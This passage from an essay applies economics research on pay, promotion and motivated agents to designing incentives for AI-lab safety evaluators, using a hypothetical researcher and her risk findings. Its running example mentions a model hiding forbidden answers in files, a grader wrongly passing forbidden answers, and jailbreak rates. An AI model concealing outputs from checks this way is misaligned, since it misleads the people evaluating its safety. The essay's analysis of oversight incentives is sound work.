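Ruth also has a reason to impress people outside the lab, since they may hire her. Bengt Holmström set out the theory of career concerns in a 1999 article. Employers use a person's results, which mix ability, effort and luck, to estimate her ability. They expect everyone to work hard, so on average hard work doesn't lead them to overestimate ability. But anyone who slacked off would look less able than she is, so people keep working even without a bonus.

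The effect is strongest early in a career, when employers know least about a person's ability. Suppose ability varies between people as much as luck varies from year to year. A surprisingly good first year then raises employers' estimate of a person's ability by half the size of the surprise, while a surprisingly good tenth year raises it by only one-eleventh of the surprise. Over a 20-year career, one extra unit of output in the first year adds about 2.6 units to later pay, compared with 0.7 for one in the tenth year. The most junior safety researchers should therefore feel this pressure most.

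Mathias Dewatripont, Ian Jewitt and Jean Tirole (1999) extended the theory to jobs with several tasks, with government agencies in mind. They found that career concerns weaken as a job's goals become more numerous and less clear, because outsiders can't tell which goal a person was pursuing. Expectations can also be self-fulfilling. If outsiders expect good researchers to produce papers, they judge researchers by their papers, so researchers write more of them.

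Another lab can read Ruth's papers but not her confidential note about a model that hides its answers. Her own lab can raise her pay for the note, but other labs can't take it into account unless hers lets her publish a version that gives nothing useful to attackers. If labs approved such versions quickly, researchers would have less reason to favour work that is publishable from the start.

### Promoting the best performer to manager

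Promotion rewards people for their current work and also fills more senior jobs. In *Promotions and the Peter Principle*, Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied how these two purposes conflict, using records of 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. The firms promoted 1,553 of these workers to manager. Benson and colleagues judged each new manager by how much their subordinates' sales improved.

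The column *The Peter Principle* (2019) reports that a worker who sold twice as much as a colleague was about 15% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But among workers who became managers, those who had sold twice as much contributed 7.5% less to their team's sales.

Selling well doesn't necessarily make someone a worse manager. Firms seem to have promoted weaker sellers only if they showed unusual promise as managers, while strong sellers got the job without it. To check this, Benson and colleagues looked at borderline candidates, who won promotion only because their firm was promoting many people that month. The stronger sellers in this group also made worse managers. Choosing purely for managerial ability would have made the average new manager 30% better by this measure.

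Firms may accept that drawback because the hope of promotion makes everyone sell harder. Firms that paid stronger commissions gave sales less weight in promotions, as one would expect if commissions and promotion are substitutes. Workers who had often shared sales with colleagues tended to make better managers, but firms were no more likely to promote them.

A safety team has more reason than a sales team to worry about promoting people to manager because of their metrics. Its manager decides which odd results deserve a closer look, and a good jailbreak rate is weak evidence of that skill. Companies such as Microsoft and IBM have separate career ladders for engineers and managers, and the "staff" levels at AI labs likewise let a lab reward someone without giving them a team to run. But if promotion to a higher technical level still depends on the same metrics, people will still have a reason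 to favour measured work over unmeasured work.

### Managers' ratings against test scores in Pakistan

Andrabi and Brown's trial, in 234 private schools in one Pakistani chain, is the most direct comparison of judgement with a formula. In one group of schools, every teacher got a 5% raise for the calendar year 2018. In a second group, raises ranged from 0 to 10% according to the manager's rating. In a third, raises had the same range but depended on pupils' progress in tests, using Barlevy and Neal's percentile method. Both performance schemes ranked teachers within their school and gave the same raise for the same rank, so they differed only in how they measured performance. Managers, who were heads or deputy heads, set each teacher four to ten criteria in advance.

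| | Managers' ratings | Test scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils' test results, compared with the flat raise | +0.086 standard deviations | +0.092 standard deviations |
| Teaching quality in recorded lessons | No noticeable change | 0.07 points lower on a seven-point scale |
| Pupils' love of learning | Higher than under test-score pay | Lower than under managers' ratings |

Test results improved by almost exactly the same amount under both schemes, including on questions from international tests that teachers could not easily have drilled pupils on, but lessons changed in different ways. In a typical 20 minutes of lesson video, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent 0.76 minutes on test preparation, compared with 0.14 in the flat-raise schools. They also shouted at pupils more. Teachers whose pay depended on ratings came to work six more days a year, up from 145.

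The evidence of harm to pupils is less certain. A combined score for social and emotional development was 0.05 standard deviations higher under ratings than under test-score pay, but this difference only just passes a lenient statistical test. Neither group differed clearly from the flat-raise schools. The strongest result is that pupils were less happy with their school when their teachers' pay depended on tests.

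Teachers reported no more favouritism under managers' ratings than under test scores, though surveys can easily miss favouritism. When managers rated imaginary teachers, they gave those with women's names the same marks as those with men's. Teachers also thought managers' ratings reflected their effort better than test scores did.

Two findings should make a lab careful about copying the scheme. Ratings had no effect on test results in the fifth of schools where teachers thought the manager judged their colleagues least accurately. These managers also worked in a system with nearly five classroom visits per teacher each year, about twice the American figure, so a lab manager who never reads the logs would probably do worse. Judgement also protects unmeasured work only if the criteria include it. Where managers had set goals focused on test scores, rating teachers against those goals harmed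 pupils' social and emotional development.

### Giving bank managers the numbers

Judgement can also suffer when managers have too little information. In 2003 a German retail bank with more than 250 branches tried giving some managers better figures. It grouped its branches by size, growth and profitability, then chose 23 at random from these groups. At every branch, the manager divided a bonus pool among the staff, and the size of the pool depended on the branch's profits. The average bonus was about 3.5% of salary. Most managers relied on their impressions, but those in the 23 branches could see how much profit each employee had brought in, and the bank told them to use this figure.

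Manthei and Sliwka found that profits rose by more than 5% in the larger branches. This fits their model, because a manager with many staff has the least time to watch each one. In smaller branches, where all staff sold every product, they sold more of the minor products and less of the main ones. Before the trial, managers had probably paid most attention to the main products.

After the bank announced the change, staff arranged more customer appointments, but they also seem to have gamed the start date by delaying the resulting sales until the new system could credit them.

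The trial compares informed judgement with uninformed judgement, so it doesn't show that a formula would beat either. The bank also had an unusually good measure, since profit covered nearly everything it wanted from its sales staff. Ruth's manager should see her jailbreak rate too, but with evidence about the work that the rate doesn't measure.

### Rewarding two kinds of research at drug companies

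Drug companies are the closest match to an AI lab, because they employ scientists whose most valuable work may take years to show results. *Balancing Incentives in Pharmaceutical Research* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2004) used 15 years of internal records from nine drug companies. These companies wanted both applied research, which produced new compounds, and basic research, which improved their understanding of disease. Patents roughly measured the applied research, but until the late 1970s nothing measured the basic research, since much of it was experienced chemists' knowledge of how animals and people react to drugs. Most of the companies therefore paid scientists largely by salary, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies they should.

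Then drug discovery came to depend more on published sciences such as biochemistry. A company could now judge a scientist's basic research by her publications and her standing among outside scientists, even if her manager couldn't understand it. Some companies began using these measures in promotion decisions, while others waited until well into the 1990s.

Companies that used promotion to reward basic research more strongly also tended to reward applied research more strongly, by increasing a team's budget after it produced important patents. The link remained when Cockburn and colleagues compared each research programme with itself over time. This fits the theory that an employer can safely reward one task more strongly once it has a way to reward the other. An earlier version, *Balancing Incentives* (1999), adds that budget rewards were weaker at companies that set research budgets more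 centrally.

Cockburn and colleagues are cautious about the result because they studied only nine companies. The result also shows only how companies set incentives, not whether those incentives led them to discover better drugs.

Some companies had tried giving basic research to a separate group, such as the institute Hoffmann-La Roche created, but these groups tended to become "ivory towers" that published many papers and contributed little to new drugs. The more common solution was a team of four to seven scientists who did both kinds of work. This is another reason to let Ruth keep running the standard test as well as reading odd transcripts.

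Publications let scientists outside a manager's control judge work that the manager can't. AI labs can apply the same principle, but they can't copy the use of publications directly, because some of the most important safety findings are confidential. The scientists judging confidential work would have to come from elsewhere in the lab or be outsiders with access.

### A review procedure for a lab

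The following procedure combines these findings. The evidence supports its parts separately, so a lab should treat the combination as a reasonable starting point.

1. Before each half-year, the manager and researcher agree on four to eight written criteria. At least half should concern unmeasured work, such as finding or ruling out a danger, making a test more trustworthy, or giving decision-makers evidence in time to use it.
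2. The researcher keeps an evidence file of at most two pages, with links to the underlying work. For each item it states the question, what she did, what she found and who used it. The metric goes in the file too, with a note on why it moved.
3. Two reviewers from outside the reporting line, with no stake in the release date, read the file and a sample of other work that they choose themselves. They write down their ratings before they talk to each other or to the manager.
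4. Reviewers give credit for a negative result if the question was worth asking and the search was thorough enough to answer it.
5. Each member of staff names up to three colleagues whose help improved their work, and says how.
6. The manager decides the final rating, explains any departure from the reviewers' view in writing, and divides a bonus pool that the lab fixed at the start.

When reviewers choose some of the work they assess, employees gain less by polishing a few showpieces. Having two reviewers also makes it harder to get a good rating by pleasing one person. Baker and colleagues note that several evaluators with different biases are harder to game than one. If the biases are independent, averaging two ratings reduces their typical size by about 29%. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias that both reviewers share, such as wanting the lab to launch before a rival.

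If two reviewers each spend three hours on each person, reviewing a team of eight takes 48 hours every half-year. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, six hours per person would raise the weight on what the reviewers saw to 0.6, compared with 0.2 for a manager who spent an hour. The review time seems a small expense compared with what these staff cost to employ.

The fifth step needs some care. Benson and colleagues warn that if firms began to reward shared sales, workers could add each other's names to their sales. Asking for a specific example makes false credit harder to claim, and reviewers can check a few of the examples.

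Suppose Ruth spent the last six months on odd transcripts while her colleague Tom improved the filter. Tom cut successful jailbreaks from 12 in 400 attempts to 2, or from 3% to 0.5%. A formula that paid $10,000 per percentage point would give him $25,000 and Ruth nothing.

Ruth then shows that the grader has been passing seven forbidden answers, both with and without Tom's filter. Counting them raises the current rate to nine in 400, or 2.25%. If the lab compares that with the old 3%, Tom's bonus drops by $17,500 to $7,500, which gives him a reason to dispute her finding. The reviewers should correct both figures. The corrected rate fell from 4.75% to 2.25%, so Tom's improvement is still 2.5 points.

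| Criterion | Tom's file | Ruth's file |
|---|---|---|
| Finding or ruling out a danger | Showed which multi-message attacks still work | Found that the model hides forbidden answers in files, and traced two other odd cases to software bugs |
| Making tests and safeguards more trustworthy | The filter stops ten more attacks in 400 | Corrected the grader, which changes how the lab reads its earlier results |
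| Evidence for decisions | A clear report on the filter's limits | Two pages before the release meeting |
| Help to others | Two teams use his training code | A colleague credits her with catching an outdated test in a risk report |

Ruth and Tom both deserve a good rating, and Ruth's should probably be higher, because the lab had been relying on a faulty test without knowing it. If the team needs a new leader, the reviewers should ask separately who makes colleagues' work better and who chooses good questions, since Tom's 2.5 points are weak evidence of either.

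Ruth's case would be harder if software bugs had produced all nine transcripts. The reviewers would still credit her for ruling out a danger and finding faults in the test, if they could see from her logs that she had looked properly. A manager who saw only the outcome might conclude that she had wasted six months.

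## Paying for uncertain research without weakening the motive to do it

When Ruth started on the odd transcripts, she couldn't know whether she would find a hidden danger or nine software bugs. A review that credits careful negative results helps her only if she still has her job when it takes place. A lab that wants such work has to decide how long to wait before judging it. It also needs people who care about the answer, and has to pay them in a way that doesn't weaken that motive.

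### Why exploration needs a long contract

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) compares exploitation (repeating a method known to work fairly well) with exploration (trying a new one that will probably fail). In his model, the work lasts two periods, each ending in success or failure. The employer sees the results but not which method the employee used, or whether she worked at all.

Suppose each period is half a year. Ruth's standard method, improving the filter, succeeds half the time. A new way of finding hidden answers has only a 40% chance of working at first. If it works once, she can expect it to work again 90% of the time, and if it fails she can go back to the standard method. The average number of successes over the year is

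standard method: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.00

new method: 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.06

The lab should want her to try the new method, but whether she does depends on when it pays her.

| Bonus | Average pay, standard method | Average pay, new method | Gain from exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 for each success | $10,000 | $10,600 | $600 |
| $20,000 for a success in the first half-year | $10,000 | $8,000 | −$2,000 |
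| $20,000 for a success in the second half-year | $10,000 | $13,200 | $3,200 |

If exploring takes more effort, $600 may not be enough to persuade Ruth to do it. A bonus for early success would make her even less likely to explore, because the standard method is more likely to succeed early. Manso's best contract for exploration therefore pays nothing for early success and rewards late success, so someone who fails and then succeeds earns more than someone who succeeds and then fails. The late bonus also discourages idleness, because if Ruth did nothing for the first half-year, she would have only the standard method to use in the second and would give up the same $3,200.

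Suppose the lab dismisses anyone who fails in the first half-year, and that keeping her job is worth $50,000 to Ruth. The new method is ten percentage points more likely to fail at first, which costs her $5,000 on average. That reduces her gain in bonus to $2,200, so she sticks with the standard method. Manso finds that an employer may do best by promising to keep people it would later prefer to dismiss. Threatening dismissal is useful only when employees are more tempted to do no work than to use the standard method.

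Because the employer can't see which method a researcher used, the cheapest contract rewards whichever result is better evidence that she explored, and sometimes that is an early failure. In Ruth's case, an early failure is 1.2 times as likely with the new method (60% against 50%), but two successes are 1.44 times as likely (36% against 25%), so the lab should pay for repeated success. In Manso's own example, the new method is riskier, with a 30% chance of working at first and 70% after a success. An early failure is then 1.4 times as likely from an explorer, while two successes are less likely, so the contract may pay for early failure. It must then also include a late bonus, because otherwise a researcher could collect the early payment by doing nothing.

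Bank of America tried something similar when it used 25 branches to test new services and gave the team in charge a target failure rate of 30%. Only 10% of the tests failed in the first year. The team's leader explained that they were trying to win over the rest of the bank: "If we have too many failures, we just won't be accepted." Executives then considered raising the target to 40%. But a team could meet such a target by running bad experiments. Manso notes that an employer with some evidence of what a person did should reward those actions as well as the results. Ruth's logs would give reviewers that evidence.

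### Testing the idea with lemonade

*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?* (Ederer and Manso, 2013) tested the theory in a laboratory with 379 people, who each ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling in the business district, with a recipe and price that worked fairly well there. The best location was near a school, but it needed a very different recipe and a lower price, so anyone who moved was likely to lose money at first.

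| How people earned money | People | Ended at the best location |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per round | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last ten rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ended after ten rounds if profits were low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with a payment if the game ended early | 78 | 65% |

People who shared in all the profits mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those paid a fixed sum explored more, but only 55% of them kept careful records, compared with 82% of those who earned money only from the last ten rounds. The threat of an early end removed most of the benefit of paying only for the last ten rounds, and a severance payment restored some of it.

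The 20-point gap between the fixed sum and the ordinary profit share could be due to chance (p = 0.09), so the experiment is better evidence for late rewards than against ordinary bonuses. It was also a game lasting about an hour, which the researchers had designed so that exploring would lead to better results. *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (Huang, 2025) registered a repeat with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

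Ordinary bonuses can help people solve a difficult problem that has a known answer. *The Effect of Incentives in Non-Routine Analytical Team Tasks*, a field experiment with more than 3,000 participants, found that a bonus made teams more likely to finish such a task. But the bonus made people in a separate, probably less motivated group less willing to explore original solutions.

### Scientists with time to fail

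The best evidence from real research concerns American biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a nonprofit, appoints scientists for about five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction freely. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder, typically gives grants of three to five years for specific projects and is less forgiving when they fail. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants.

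They first checked that Hughes tolerated early failure. It ended 15.5% of appointments at the first review and 28.3% at the second, and a scientist's recent achievements clearly affected only the second decision. Scientists who lost their appointments received two more years of funding while they looked for other money. For each review, scientists submitted only their five best papers from the period, although they typically published about 25.

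Hughes picks people who are already doing well, so a simple comparison would flatter it. Azoulay and colleagues estimated each scientist's chance p of an appointment from things such as earlier high-impact papers, NIH funding and years of experience. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

p / (1 − p)

A prize winner with a 50% chance of appointment got nine times the weight of one with a 10% chance. They then compared the change in each group's output from before the appointments to after, which removes any fixed difference in talent. They left out 49 scientists who had no close match in the other group.

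In this comparison, a Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than anything they had written before their appointment. That pattern fits exploration better than talent alone, which should produce more successes without more failures. Their work also used newer topic keywords and overlapped less with their earlier research.

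The study can't show that the long contract caused all this. Hughes scientists also had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. The selection committee may have been good at spotting people who were about to branch out. Five-year terms, freedom and detailed feedback also came together, so a lab that copied only one of them might get much less of the benefit.

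### Long contracts in a fast field

Hughes scientists pulled ahead only four or five years after their appointment. By then, an AI lab would be many models past the one Ruth was studying, so a five-year contract for a single project would make little sense. But a period in Manso's model lasts only as long as it takes to find out whether an attempt has worked, which was a few minutes in the lemonade game. If AI tools let Ruth test an idea in three weeks, she could fail three times and succeed on the fourth attempt within a quarter.

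Fast change also makes a discovery less valuable. In Manso's illustration, trying the new method loses 0.2 successes in the first period and gains an average of 0.06 in each later one, so it is worthwhile only if the lab can use the result for at least four more periods. That is 12 weeks if a period lasts three weeks, but two years if it lasts six months. Labs should therefore be most patient with research whose results will outlast the current model, which might include a technique for finding hidden answers but not an explanation of one model's odd habit.

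The lab can protect the researcher without committing to the project. It might promise Ruth that for 18 months no failed project will count towards a poor rating or dismissal. Colleagues would tell her every few weeks what they thought of the work, and she could drop a question whenever she liked. At the end, reviewers would judge a few of her best pieces of work, as Hughes does. The 18 months is a guess, but Manso's model supports the frequent feedback, because in it nobody can explore efficiently without finding out when an attempt has failed.

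Shares that vest over four years can discourage exploration if a dismissed employee loses whatever hasn't vested, even though they resemble the late reward Manso recommends. If Ruth had $1 million in unvested shares, a ten-point higher chance of dismissal would cost her $100,000 on average, far more than the $3,200 she gained from exploring in the earlier example. The lab could let shares keep vesting for a year after dismissal, which would work like the severance payment in the lemonade game. It should put the promise in writing, since staff have less reason to trust an informal one when the lab's future is uncertain.

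### When a reward weakens the motive

Patience won't help much if the way a lab pays for research makes people less interested in doing it. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole have offered two explanations for how this effect, called motivation crowding-out, could happen. In *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (2003), the employer knows something the employee doesn't, such as how dull a task is or how much managers trust her. If Ruth's manager suddenly offers her $50 for each transcript she reads, she may conclude that he expects her to skip them. Someone who had done the job for years and already knew how much her manager trusted her would learn less from the offer.

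*Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006) is about reputation. Suppose ten people at Ruth's lab would volunteer to read extra transcripts out of conviction, and being known as one of them is worth $3,000 to her. The lab then offers volunteers $1,000 each, and ten more people sign up for the money. Anyone who sees Ruth reading transcripts can now be only 50% sure that she cares, so her reputation is worth $1,500, and the $1,000 payment doesn't make up for the loss. A bonus of $5,000 would leave her better off even if it attracted 30 people who wanted only the money and reduced the value of her reputation to $750.

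This suggests that small, public rewards for admirable work are the riskiest, which fits the best-known experiments. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), students at the University of Haifa answered 50 questions from an IQ test. Students who earned nothing per answer got about 28 right on average, compared with 23 for those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer and about 34 for those who earned one or three shekels. Individual scores varied a great deal, however. In a comparison quoted by Decision Science News, the median score was 24 in the tenth-of-a-shekel group and 37 in the one-shekel group. That 13-question difference was as large as the gap between the lower and upper quartiles within the one-shekel group.

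The second experiment in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay At All* is closer to safety work. In it, 180 Israeli schoolchildren went from house to house in pairs, collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected the most, about 239 shekels. Pairs paid 1% of what they raised collected 154, and those paid 10% collected 219.

When a payment changes how people see an obligation, the change can be hard to reverse. In *A fine is a price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini found that Israeli parents arrived late at day-care centres more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. The parents didn't become more punctual when the centres dropped the fine.

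### Field tests that found little harm

Later evidence makes crowding-out look less common. In *Do monetary incentives undermine performance on intrinsically enjoyable tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce reviewed more than 100 tests of whether pay harms enjoyable work. Esteves-Sorenson explains in an interview with Madrian, in *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, that a typical test had only 15 participants and that none reported time spent, output and speed together. A researcher who looked only at time could mistake faster work for a loss of interest.

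They then ran their own test with volunteers who tasted and rated cookies. One group earned 75 cents per cookie in the first session and learned at the start of the second that the pay had stopped. Another group never earned anything. The pay led people to rate 62% more cookies and work 29% faster while it lasted. After it stopped, they still rated slightly more cookies than the unpaid group, whereas crowding-out implies they would rate fewer.

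But their ratings seem to have become sloppier, although the evidence is only suggestive. Esteves-Sorenson suggests that people were reacting to a disappointment. Still, a possible drop in quality should worry a safety lab more than it would a cookie maker. If Ruth's lab cancelled a bonus for reading transcripts, she might read just as many but less carefully.

Other results are mixed. *Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation for Weight Loss?* reports two field experiments in which payments did not weaken people's own wish to lose weight. But Chao (2017), in *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving*, reported crowding-out among donors, and another team replicated the result in 2024.

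Recognition may motivate people when small payments don't. In *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack recruited hairdressers in Zambia to sell condoms for a public health organisation. Hairdressers rewarded with a public display of their sales put in more effort than those offered either small or large payments.

I think crowding-out is a real risk for some safety bonuses but a poor argument against paying safety staff well. Giving Ruth $10 for each correct verdict would be about the worst design, because the sum is trivial beside her salary and it puts a price on work she does from conviction. A raise after a thorough review has neither fault. A lab could also show her how accurate her verdicts are, as Pennsylvania did for its surgeons. If it starts a bonus, it should announce the end date at the start. Pay did not harm performance in a third group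 of cookie tasters, who knew from the beginning that they would be paid only for the first session.

### Matching people to the mission

A lab can also look for people who need less persuading. Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak's *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) shows how this changes the best bonus. Let π be what a success is worth to the employer and θ what it is worth to the employee because she believes in the mission. If effort sets the chance of success and costs her ½e², she chooses e = b + θ. The employer's best bonus and her resulting effort are then

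b = (π − θ) / 2

e = (π + θ) / 2

as long as θ is smaller than π. With π = 0.8, an employee who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. One with θ = 0.4 gets half that bonus and succeeds 60% of the time.

In the earlier model, Ruth's own interest in the work didn't change the best bonus, because the lab could lower her salary to offset the bonus. Besley and Ghatak assume that salary can't fall below a floor, so a bonus costs the employer money, and a motivated employee saves the employer some of it. They also warn that staff who chose an organisation for its mission may resist changing that mission. A safety team hired for its faith in one research approach might be slow to accept evidence against that approach.

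Scientists seem willing to give up pay for work they value. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared the job offers that individual biologists received at the same time. Offers that let them publish paid about a quarter less. Comparing different people would hide any such trade-off, because the strongest candidates tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom. The study covered a small group of biologists more than 20 years ago, and its result may not hold for AI researchers, whose shares are often worth far more than their salary. But it suggests that freedom to publish, or to choose one's own questions, could be a valuable part of an offer.

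A lab might fear that advertising good careers would attract people who care only about themselves. Nava Ashraf and colleagues tested this when Zambia was hiring for a new kind of community health job (*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*, 2020). Recruitment posters stressed career prospects in some districts and service to the community in others. Everyone hired got the same job with the same prospects, so later differences in performance came from who had applied.

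The career posters attracted some less community-minded applicants, but mainly among the less able ones, whom the selection panels turned down. The people hired through these posters were more able and just as committed. They visited 29% more households, and child malnutrition in their areas fell by 25%. Results from the Rwandan teaching trial were similarly reassuring about who applies for jobs with performance pay.

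These results support offering safety researchers good careers, provided the lab selects carefully, but they are weaker evidence about offering them fortunes. A Zambian health worker with a chance of promotion faces a much smaller temptation than an AI researcher with millions of dollars in shares, and supervisors can count household visits more easily than they can judge how carefully someone reads a log.

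### Asking about a worthless share

Fore, citing Axios, reports that in 2026 Anthropic's interviewers tried to gauge candidates' commitment by asking how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Dario Amodei had reportedly worried that the sums on offer would make it harder to keep employees committed to the mission. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would not be happy and that they wanted to do good while building a lasting business.

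That answer is hard to interpret because a person can dislike losing a fortune and still support the decision that caused the loss. Candidates can also guess what the interviewer hopes to hear, and Fore notes that some spend more than $4,000 on private coaching to get hired.

Suppose 60 of 100 candidates would really put safety first, and 54 of those 60 answer the question the way the company wants. If 16 of the other 40 do too, 77% of those who pass would put safety first. If coaching raises that 16 to 34, the share falls to 61%, barely above the 60% expected from choosing at random. Twelve candidates would then fail, and six of them would be people the company wanted.

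Past behaviour is harder to fake. An interviewer could ask about a time when the candidate reported a result that damaged their own project, then check the story with former colleagues. The lab could also give candidates test results that include a few odd transcripts and see who investigates them without being asked.

The question about the stock may still be worth asking because it warns candidates, before they join, that the company might one day sacrifice its share price for safety. Anyone who couldn't accept that can work elsewhere, and those who do join can remind the company's leaders of the question if that day comes.

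## Paying the people who judge risk and report problems

Anthropic's interview question about a worthless share describes an extreme case, but a risk evaluator faces a milder version before every release. Suppose Ruth holds $2 million in her lab's shares, and the price would fall by 5% if the lab announced the two-week delay she asked for. Her request would cost her $100,000, nearly six times the bonus she could have earned for Tuesday's work on the filter. She couldn't easily avoid the loss by selling first, because American law generally forbids employees from trading on unpublished information that would move the price.

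The money probably matters most when the evidence is unclear. Few researchers with proof of a serious danger would hide it for $100,000. But on that Wednesday Ruth had nine odd transcripts, and there was a fair chance that software bugs explained all of them. She could have decided, without lying to anyone, that the transcripts could wait until after the release.

Her shares also give her a reason to be careful, since a serious accident would lower the price too. Suppose the problem has a probability p of causing an accident that cuts the price by 40%. Then

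cost to Ruth of a delay = 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000

average cost to Ruth of releasing now = p × 0.40 × $2,000,000 = p × $800,000

If she considers only her shares, she should want the delay when p is above 12.5%. Most people outside the lab would want it at a much lower probability, because the fall in the share price doesn't reflect most of the harm to them. Even if the accident would make the shares worthless, her threshold would fall only to 5%.

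### The case for paying evaluators in cash

Adam Scholl, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2024 that AI companies were making a basic mistake by paying nearly all their staff largely in equity, including the people who decide whether a new model is safe to build and release. Everyone responsible for warning of danger therefore stood to lose a lot of money by doing so. Scholl proposed paying risk evaluators in cash instead.

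Cost is the easiest objection to answer, because Scholl's proposal would replace equity with cash only for evaluators. If a lab had 50 evaluators who each earned $900,000 a year, two-thirds of it in equity, replacing their shares would take another $30 million in cash each year, which a leading lab could easily afford. Doing the same for 1,000 researchers at that pay would take $600 million a year.

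Evaluators are harder to recruit if they are paid in cash instead of shares. Anyone at Anthropic who had taken cash instead of options would have missed most of the rise in its share price. If labs gave evaluators only the grant-day value of the shares in cash, ambitious candidates might prefer to train models. A lab could offer extra cash to make up for the gains they might miss, or put the money into a broad stock fund. Paying evaluators less would remove the conflict of interest but also drive away people who care about both safety and money.

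A lab would also have to define who counts as an evaluator. One employee might test models, repair a filter and review other people's risk reports, then move to a product team next year. Defining the role would make moves like this more awkward. But I don't think this is a strong objection, because a lab should already know who is responsible for its risk assessments.

The boundary problem is more serious among top executives. A 5% fall in Anthropic's share price from the offer price would cut about $12 million from the value of the restricted shares each Amodei sibling received in 2026. Paying Ruth in cash makes her finding more trustworthy, but it doesn't change the interests of the people who decide what to do with it.

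A clever objection is that evaluators should hold shares because a warning is more convincing when the person giving it stands to lose money. Colleagues may also listen more readily to someone who stands to lose as much as they do, and may see an evaluator paid on different terms as an outsider. One reply is that a lab should respond to the evidence in a warning, preferably by following rules it set in advance, and not to how much the evaluator stands to lose. Labs don't always do this, so the objection has some force inside the company. It has less outside, where people often can't tell which announcements raise a company's share price and which lower it.

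Equity can make an evaluator's warning more persuasive, but only if the evaluator gives one. If equity leads five evaluators to stay quiet and makes a sixth more persuasive, the lab is probably worse off. Even the person who objected to Scholl that equity makes warnings more persuasive thought labs should pay evaluators in cash.

Another suggestion was to pay evaluators nothing until events proved them right, and then give them a huge prize. This would exclude anyone without savings, and evaluators who ran short of money would be easier to bribe. It would also reward only warnings that were later proved right, but a good warning often prevents the event that would have proved it.

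### Joe Carlsmith's choice

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had to weigh these arguments when he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its Claude models. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he wrote that he would try to keep his finances comfortable enough that he could leave the company or see its shares lose value. Scholl asked why Carlsmith was taking equity at all.

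Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He said it could bias his judgement and, even if he judged correctly, set his interests against the world's. But he didn't want to turn the money down casually. He could give much of it away, and he also valued security, freedom in his later career and the ability to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed. He also pointed out that paying people in cash doesn't make them neutral, since an employee may keep quiet to protect a salary.

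Another Anthropic employee in the discussion said that equity hardly affected their decisions. They thought friends, colleagues and the wish to keep a respected job were much stronger influences, and they had legally pledged half their shares to charity. Others replied that people are poor judges of what sways them. A pledge also doesn't remove the conflict, because someone who plans to give shares away still wants them to be valuable. Other biases need attention too, but they don't justify ignoring this one.

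Cash also has to come at the right time. The table compares four ways of paying Ruth's $2 million, assuming half has vested and half has yet to vest.

| How the lab pays Ruth | Her loss if the price falls 5% | Unpaid sum she loses if dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Shares, which she keeps | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Shares, which a broker sells as soon as they vest | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Cash, on the same schedule as the shares | $0 | $1 million |
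| Cash, paid monthly as she works | $0 | $0 |

Cash in instalments protects Ruth from the market but not from her employer, because she would lose the unpaid part if she were dismissed over an unwelcome finding. Monthly cash avoids this, although she would still lose her future salary if dismissed, and she would have less reason to stay at the lab. I think labs should pay the people who run release tests and write risk reports in monthly cash, starting with a short list of named jobs. There is no evidence from inside a lab that this would change what evaluators report, so the best available evidence comes from a trial in a very different business.

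### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many industrial plants to get an independent pollution audit each year. The plants chose and paid the auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different arrangement that four economists tested with the state's pollution regulator.

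Under the ordinary system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably made up readings without measuring anything.

The trial covered all 473 plants in two regions that needed this kind of audit. Duflo and colleagues put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

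1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor by lot, and the plant could not choose another.
2. A central fund paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed the same.

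Towards the end, the engineers also made back-checks at plants under the ordinary system. Auditors there reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system | 73% | 19% |
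| New system | 39% | 14% |

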